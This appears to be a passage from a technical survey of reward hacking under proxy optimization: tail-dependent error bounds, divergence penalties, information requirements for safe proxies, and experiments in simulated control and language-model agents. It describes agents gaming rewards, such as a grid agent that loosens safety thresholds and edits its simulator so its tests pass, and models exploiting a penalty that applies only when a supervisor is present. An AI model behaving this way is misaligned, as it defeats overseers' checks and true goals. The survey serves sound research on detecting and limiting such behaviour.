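Suppose that P(error > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of the extreme outputs from one in a billion to 1 percent. This adds about 15 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the errors are independent of true value, the extreme outputs are no better than average, so average true value does not change. With exponential errors of mean 1, the same change in the policy at t = 1,000 adds about 10 to the score with a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t does not reduce the divergence.

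The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which could still improve true value. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. It can increase proxy reward by making exploits more extreme, but to keep KL fixed it must then exploit less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers. Once exploits earn high proxy reward, lowering quality sacrifices less of that reward than exploiting less often.

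The previous section's quantilizers avoid the problem by capping the probability ratio itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a compromise, the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) × log E over y drawn from π₀ of [ (π(y) / π₀(y))^α ]

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows without limit. In the example with t = 1,000, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 nats, compared with 0.15 for KL. At t = 1,000,000 it is 18.4 nats, so it rises as exploits become more extreme, whereas KL falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an order-2 limit of 0.15 nats allows the average error to rise by at most 0.40 standard deviations, which here is 0.35 points instead of 15.

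Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for errors with tails like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases where θ is below 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring token strings, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme scores more than a KL penalty did and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward. The choice of divergence can therefore matter as much as the size of the limit.

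It is less clear whether today's reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring token strings. The best string it found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search was not exhaustive, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

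Developers could also rule out heavy-tailed errors by clipping the reward to a fixed range. But this causes a different problem when the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### The information a safe proxy needs

An independent error leaves the policy no worse than it started, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a strong optimizer ends up far below its starting point. In the paper's model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes, and an agent that fully understands its environment picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. In one example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is asked to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens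 the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

They compare performance with two reference values:

- The contemporary value is the best that a policy can do on average without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
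- The primordial value is the best average result of fully optimizing a reward function that contains no information about the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world into something that people almost certainly would not want.

They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and well below the contemporary value, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two. In this model, incompetence is therefore safer than competence with the wrong goal, which is unsafe.

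The main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep average performance at or above the threshold V†:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when the agent optimizes an uninformed reward function. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the numbers in the brackets. The factor p measures attainability. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

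A toy case in the paper explains where the two factors come from. Each outcome is independently safe with a small probability s, while a random policy is safe with a much higher probability. Each outcome is attainable with probability 1/L, which can be modelled by sorting the outcomes at random into L groups and making only one group attainable. The designer does not know which group, so the outcome with the highest proxy score in each group has to be safe for a large share of the groups. Raising that outcome's probability of being safe from s to v takes at least KL(v ‖ s) bits per group. The groups are independent, so the requirements add up, and Jensen's inequality gives a total of at least L × KL(v ‖ s) bits.

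If s is one in 1,000, v is 0.5 and L is a million, each group needs about 4 bits, for a total of 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. If s is 2^−1000, the total is still only about 62 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues need much larger numbers to call the requirement prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, but they don't measure either quantity. The count also includes everything the proxy has learned about human preferences, so for a reward model built on a language model, it includes what was learned from the training text as well as from the preference labels.

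The weakest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one blackout is bad would teach the agent nothing about a blackout in the next town. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from a few judgments to many similar cases.

Marklund and colleagues answer this in part with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into known cells, with identical rewards within a cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. If all outcomes in a cell are attainable or unattainable together, which the researchers think is roughly plausible, this chance is the same as for a single outcome and generalization hardly helps. But if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the chance of reaching the cell is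 about one in 1,000 and the bound shrinks a thousandfold. The theorem also excludes general principles that apply across many cells, such as a rule against harming people. The researchers leave other forms of generalization to future work.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy revised their reference values. They replaced the contemporary value with a baseline value, which is the result of deploying no agent. They replaced the primordial value with an orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a program. The more of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value a loss covers, the more catastrophic it is, so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but does not come close to catastrophe. In a small grid example, the baseline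 value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has deprived people of about half of what they had built up or would have gained without it.

The new baseline is easier to interpret because a designer can usually choose not to deploy an agent, while nobody would seriously consider deploying an untrained one. However, the paper is about definitions and does not make the March theorem any less dependent on independent rewards.

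### Goldilocks' Law

If a fully optimized proxy is dangerous, a partly optimized one may still be useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Start from P₀, which picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and shift probability towards those with high expected proxy scores f̂:

P_λ(policy) ∝ P₀(policy) × exp(λ f̂(policy))

λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and a very large λ gives an almost pure maximizer. The theorem states that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget beats the contemporary value at some λ above zero. It requires only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

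The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent normal noise. A small enough η brings the information below any budget. At λ = 0, average true value then rises with λ at a rate of

η × (average variance of true value among the uninformed policies)

This is positive, so a little optimization pressure must help. The noise drops out because it is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one.

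The theorem is much weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees some improvement but sets no minimum size for it. For example, if the variance is 0.04 and η is 0.01, true value initially rises by 0.0004 per unit of λ. The theorem also applies to a proxy chosen for the proof rather than the one a developer has, and the slope at λ = 0 does not show where true value peaks.

The calculation does suggest a useful test for other proxies. For any policy of this exponential form, in a fixed environment,

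d(true value)/dλ = Cov(proxy score, true value)

where the covariance is over the choices that the policy makes at the current λ. At λ = 0, a designer can estimate it by scoring a sample from the base policy on both measures. If it is positive, light optimization helps. At higher pressure, the sample has to come from the current policy, because the relation between proxy and true value may have changed.

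### How the budget should grow with the data

The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues also implies how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of preference data. Its full form includes the standard deviation σ of true rewards and the fraction p of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can improve its average true reward by more than

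σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. For the KL budget, a standard inequality gives, for any t > 0,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best the policy can do is to pick the top response among roughly 2pM normal draws, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

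A designer can come within a constant factor of the upper bound by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to get their full ranking, and using a policy that chooses from this ranked set. The bound keeps the same form when raters make random mistakes, with a constant that depends on the amount of noise.

They therefore advise developers to let K grow like log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, log(pM) is about 5.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 800. Doubling the data adds only 0.69 nats to the budget. The advice is hard to apply literally because p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. If p were 0.01, the budget would rise by 2.3 nats.

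The experiments with the 70-billion-parameter gold model tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For best-of-n with error-free labels, the table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each function of M explains.

| Proxy size (parameters) | √log M | √M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99% | 80% |
| 4 billion | 97% | 72% |

The √log M fit was also 99 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fit for the two smaller proxies was still 95 to 96 percent. Replacing best-of-n with an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning made little difference.

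These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range and is nearly linear in log M there. In statistical tests, the square root fit better than a straight line for the two larger proxies, but the tests could not separate the two forms for the smallest. The fits also concern the height of the peak, and the researchers used the gold model to find that peak. The fits therefore do not test whether a developer could have used log(pM) to decide where to stop.

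### What makes true performance fall

Aouad and colleagues' upper bound on performance levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so it predicts a plateau. The bound allows performance to fall but does not explain why it would. In their construction, the proxy is the posterior mean, the best estimate of each response's true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average true reward then equals its average proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy more strongly cannot lower true reward on average. For performance to fall, the proxy must rate some outputs higher than the available evidence supports, and the optimizer must find them.

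Heavy tails can cause this, but normal errors are enough. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose half the answers are correct, the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

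| Minimum score | Share of answers that pass | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 66% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7% |

Correct answers score better on average, so mild selection helps. But scores for wrong answers vary more, so the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers. A KL limit of about 1 nat would stop optimization close to the best point, while optimizing without any limit would make the policy perform far worse than the base policy.

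For best-of-n, the paper estimates the number of samples at which the top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one:

n* ≈ exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. In the example this is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, it is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide to scale and does not give the exact best n, but it shows how sensitive the safe amount of optimization is to a quantity that developers rarely measure.

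In this example the error depends on the true value, which Kwa and colleagues also consider the likeliest reason why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though reward models appear to have light tails. They show that it is not enough for a proxy to be right on average at every level of quality. Let true value be standard normal, and let the error have a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1 and be zero otherwise. Excellent outputs then have no errors to lift them, and almost all extremely high scores go to outputs with a true value of at most 1. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of average true value. A direct calculation gives a peak of about 0.7, a dip to about 0.3 and then a slow rise towards 1, because the best of the noisy outputs need the least luck.)

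Some forms of dependence between true value and error don't cause true value to fall. If the two are jointly normal, expected true value is a linear function of the proxy score, whatever their correlation, so a proxy that helps at first keeps helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that correlation changes the slope, but that the slope stays positive whenever true value varies more than the error.

The other example combines dependence with a heavy tail and has a much worse result. True value is never negative and averages 1, and outputs with low true value tend to have the largest errors. In one version, selecting outputs with a proxy score above 100 reduces average true value to about one in 10,000, close to the minimum. In this example, average true value falls even faster with a lighter tail, because a large error is then a clearer sign of a bad output. The weight of the tail alone therefore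 does not determine how harmful optimization is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average true value goes to minus infinity as selection on the proxy strengthens. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs. Checking the proxy's bias and typical error at each quality level would not reveal the problem, because only the rarest errors cause it.

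They suspect that feedback between a system and its users can produce such errors. In a simple simulation, a recommender adapts to what a user asks for, while the user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, proxy and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8, which would look reassuring in a test. But the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

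The covariance rule from Goldilocks' Law covers all these cases in which optimization first helps and then harms. True value starts to fall when higher proxy scores go with lower true value among the outputs the policy now produces. In the example of correct and wrong answers, higher scores go with higher true value across all answers, but with lower true value among those that score above 3. A developer who validates the proxy only on base-policy outputs would see the positive correlation and have no warning that it reverses at high scores.

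## Simulated control tasks: smaller agents, coarser actions, noisier sensors, shorter training

Mathematics alone cannot show how limiting the optimizer will affect real training runs, so researchers also test it in simulations. Because they write both the proxy and the true reward, they can train an agent on the proxy, score it on the true reward and change one restriction at a time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied network size in this way. Depending on the task, the largest network had roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

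### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four environments. In a traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulation that uses data from Austin, Texas, it can raise, lower or maintain the level of social-distancing rules each day. In a glucose simulation, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

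The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used the wrong quantities, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Sudden fall |
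| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Quantity | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Area | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Weights | No fall |
| COVID | Political cost missing | Quantity | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Quantity | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Quantity | Gradual fall |

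True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. True reward fell in three of the four cases where the proxy used the wrong quantities, but in only one of the four where it used the wrong weights. This pattern is plausible because a proxy with the wrong weights still rewards everything that matters, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish it.

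### The car that stops merging

In one traffic task, cars from an on-ramp have to join a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the ramp car stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.6, so blocking the ramp scores higher on the proxy. Over a kilometre, this saves each of the 20 highway drivers less than four seconds but keeps the driver on the ramp from ever arriving.

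A developer could avoid this by using a small enough network, but would have to know what size is small enough. For this task, the researchers chose a network with a single hidden layer of four units as their example of acceptable behaviour. For the same merge with a different flawed reward, they chose one with two layers of 96 units. A size that works with one proxy may therefore be a poor guide to the size needed for another.

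Because the shift is sudden, it is hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

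The correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have given much warning either. It was positive for most of the trained agents, including ones that did badly on the true reward. The researchers calculated it over 30 runs of a single policy, so it only compares runs of that policy. It does not measure the effect of switching to a different policy, which caused the harm.

### When larger networks did no harm

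In the Riverraid "pacifist run", the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which normally comes from shooting enemies. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. The proxy looks badly wrong, but restricting the network would have lowered the true reward. (Some agents did find a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely.)

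Larger networks also did not lower true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, health in the COVID task or smooth movement in Riverraid, so there was no drop for a smaller network to prevent. The researchers note that reward hacking, their term for gaming a flawed reward, did not occur when the proxy and true rewards were very highly correlated.

Two of the five harmful cases are also debatable. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it includes a political penalty for acting before the public can see a problem. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. At the prices the researchers assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit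 and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. Many patients would prefer the larger network. The traffic cases are clearer evidence that extra capacity can do harm.

### Training time, rounded actions and poorer observations

Pan and colleagues also tested three other restrictions, each in a single task.

In Riverraid, with the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Larger networks had done no harm under the same proxy, so stopping training early would have helped here, but shrinking the network would not have.

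The traffic experiment varied the precision of actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 0.5, for example, an acceleration of 0.37 becomes 0.5. As the steps got finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, which is the pattern expected if coarser actions flatten the curve. This is the best sign in the study that a restriction can do more than slow the optimizer down, although it comes from one task and one network size.

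The network-size results are harder to interpret. Proxy reward rose with size while true reward fell, which is what would happen if larger networks simply moved further along a fixed curve relating the two rewards. Testing this would require stopping a large network's training at a small network's proxy score and comparing their true rewards, but the researchers did not report such a test.

The observation experiment varied the share of the population that gets a random COVID test. The agent sees the test results but not the true number of infections. If 2 percent of people are infected, an estimate from 100 random tests has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 tests. More testing left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward. Poor testing adds noise to what the agent sees and restricts what it can do, because it cannot respond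 to an outbreak it has not noticed. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Good and bad policies often get nearly the same proxy score. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) illustrates this with two hand-coded cleaning robots, one that carries dirt to a bin and one that hides whatever dirt it is standing on. Over 20 random layouts, they averaged 23.9 and 24.0 on the proxy but 3.6 and 0.0 on the true reward. With proxy scores this close, a small restriction on an agent could determine which behaviour it learns. Coarse actions, for example, would favour whichever behaviour requires less fine control. A developer who does not know what the exploit is therefore cannot tell in advance whether a restriction will encourage or discourage it.

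### Why true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation for the fall in true reward. For any policy, let η(s, a) be how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, and the policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its entries:

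J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. These points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the space. Optimizing a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction within the solid, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ.

If the angle between proxy and true reward is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually, the optimizer reaches a face of the solid and cannot go straight on. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

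A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Two possible true rewards, A and B, point 60 degrees to either side of the proxy. The optimizer moves one unit along the proxy and hits a wall, which turns its path 60 degrees away from A and into the direction of B.

| Point on the path | Proxy | True reward if it is A | True reward if it is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
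| One unit along the wall | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

A and B, the two possible true rewards, are equally close to the proxy, and they rise together until the path reaches the wall. After that, more optimization wipes out the whole gain if A is the true reward and triples it if B is. Each additional wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true reward more likely.

### A stopping rule and its cost

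Suppose a designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. If the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward, which falls once that angle exceeds 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit when moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the example, ‖R‖ is 1 and θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 0.87. The proxy gains 1 per unit before the wall and 0.5 after it, so the rule stops at the wall. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and the optimizer would carry on.

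If the bound is correct, the rule prevents any fall in true reward. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, as it does when the optimizer always takes the steepest path, the rule picks the point on the path where the worst-case true reward is highest. But it has to stop once any reward within the angle could fall, so in the example it gives up two-thirds of the available reward if B is right.

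The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. The researchers generated pairs of random rewards and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. That figure depends on the mix of proxies, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

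The experiment controlled optimization through the randomness of the agent's actions. One method added an entropy bonus to the reward, and the other chose each action with a probability that grew exponentially with its expected future reward. Less randomness meant more optimization, so the experiment tested noisy actions and limited optimization as a single remedy. In the 19.3 percent of cases where the true reward fell as optimization increased, some amount of randomness gave a better true reward than full optimization, in keeping with the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues. In the other 80.7 percent, no amount of added randomness improved on full optimization.

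The stopping rule prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but it also gave up some of that reward. The average loss was about 10 percent in random environments, 20 percent in tree-shaped ones, 30 percent in ordinary grids and 44 percent in grids with a cliff to avoid. Losses varied widely. In random environments, the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, but the worst was nearly 100 percent. In every type of environment, at least three-quarters of the runs gained nothing from stopping early.

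The researchers wrote both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A designer would have to estimate it by measuring the true reward on a sample of behaviour, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too small. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

In a follow-up test, true reward fell less when agents gave less weight to future rewards. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, a fitted line puts the average fall at 0.003 for agents that counted only the next reward and 0.010 for agents that counted future rewards almost fully. This is weak evidence that short-sightedness is a useful restriction, because the weight on future rewards explained only about 1 percent of the variation. The test also discounted the true reward, so it changed the goal along with the agent.

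### Limits on distance and noisy actions

Later work on the same tasks has mostly restricted how far an agent may move from a base policy, instead of making the agent smaller. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained agents on the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, and the traffic agents again blocked the on-ramp. It swapped the two glucose rewards, so that cost was the proxy and health the true objective. The paper then penalized distance from the base policy in two ways. One compared action probabilities, as RLHF does, and the other compared occupancy measures, which also reflect the states the agent reaches.

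| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, agents did far worse than the base policy. Penalizing changes in action prevented this collapse but brought almost no improvement on the base policy in the COVID and glucose tasks. Small changes in action can also add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in occupancy brought about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, and 21 percent in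 the COVID task. The peak is also higher with this penalty, so the benefit doesn't come only from stopping the agent earlier on the same curve.

χ² divergence gave the best results in the traffic and glucose tasks. It equals exp(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence from the previous section. However, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, and a developer could not normally know which strength that is.

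Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train agents against the least favourable reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy, and they choose that correlation by worst-case performance, without using the true reward. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true reward was competitive. The method changes the objective and leaves the agent's capacity unchanged.

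Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in an agent's actions, can make agents fail at control tasks that require precision, even where agents without the bonus succeed. This matches the earlier calculation about noise and narrow peaks.

### Pretrained agents in small worlds

These experiments can establish causes because they change only one factor at a time. Pan and colleagues kept the proxy and the environment fixed, so the change in network size caused the agents to stop merging. But their networks were trained from scratch on a single task. A large pretrained model has already learned a great deal before it receives its first reward, and it may find an exploit, or fail to look for anything better, for different reasons.

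In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid tasks. Before training, all the models scored close to the minimum and showed no gap between the visible reward and the hidden true reward, but training created one.

In one task, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. Making the model smaller did not help, since models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest scored about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the true reward, where completing laps would have earned about 50.

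In another task, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the agent is supposed to avoid it either way. Larger models earned more true reward on this task. The two smallest scored near 0, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25. At both larger sizes, visible reward was still about 15 points higher than true reward. This evidence on size is weak because the largest model had not fully converged on these two tasks when training ended, but the trend is the opposite of the one in the traffic results. Experiments with gold reward models test policy size in language models more directly.

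Çağatan and Zhao also tried adding randomness. A small entropy bonus made no difference to the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in the supervisor task but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, and training reinforced it before the models had tried the safe route. Randomness in individual word choices rarely produces the long, consistent sequence of different moves needed to discover that route.

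## Language models scored by a gold reward model: search, training length and size

Researchers can't write down the true reward for an open-ended answer as they did for the control tasks, so experiments on language models usually use a gold reward model instead. Gao and colleagues established this approach in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than current ones.

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. A policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, kept 10 percent for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

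For best-of-n, the gain in gold score follows the formula given earlier, R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

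The formulas imply that best-of-n loses more of its gain than reinforcement learning when optimization continues past the peak. At twice the KL of the peak, best-of-n keeps 83 percent of its peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92 percent. At four times the KL, best-of-n keeps none of it and reinforcement learning keeps 61 percent. But if best-of-n peaks at n = 100, reaching four times the KL takes about 5 million samples. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reaches it in only twice as many steps as the peak, because KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

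Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods and reached better gold scores, so extra capacity in the reward model reduces the decline in gold score as optimization continues. Training on four times as many comparisons also helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

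### When best-of-n has a peak

The simplest way to restrict search is to choose a small n, which helps only if true reward eventually falls as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns, in which true reward rises throughout, rises then falls, falls then rises, or falls throughout.

To see what decides between them, replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let r(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is

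f(n) = ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Integrating by parts and then differentiating gives the effect of a slightly larger n:

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) × uⁿ(−log u) du

This sums the slopes of true reward across all percentiles, with weights that depend on n. The weight is largest at the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. A peak must therefore exist if the weighted sum is positive at n = 1 and true reward decreases as the proxy score rises through its very highest values.

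Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of true reward among the lowest proxy scores as their criterion, instead of the weighted sum. This can mislead, because if true reward rises across the lowest 1 percent of proxy scores and falls just as steeply everywhere else, even best-of-2 lowers average true reward. They also state that any bounded true reward gives at most one peak or trough, but the formula guarantees this only if r(u) changes direction at most once. For example, with r(u) = 1 + u − 2u³⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰⁰, best-of-n averages 1.57 at n = 3, 0.59 at n = 150 and 1.82 at n = 10,000.

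If true reward never falls as the proxy percentile rises, a larger n never does harm, however much detail the proxy leaves out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" for any proxy that is a simplified version of the goal.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy score. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale 1/λ to the proxy scores and taking the top answer, so adding noise and searching less hard are the same remedy here. Khalaf and colleagues' other variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the best of that many answers. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest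 possible for the same average proxy score. It is therefore an efficient optimizer, but true reward under best-of-Poisson also rises and then falls.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting where true reward stops rising. Using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, it converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n, λ or Poisson rate at which the derivative of true reward is zero. For soft best-of-n, this is the point where true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the selected answers, consistent with the covariance rule from Goldilocks' Law. The true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive for routine use.

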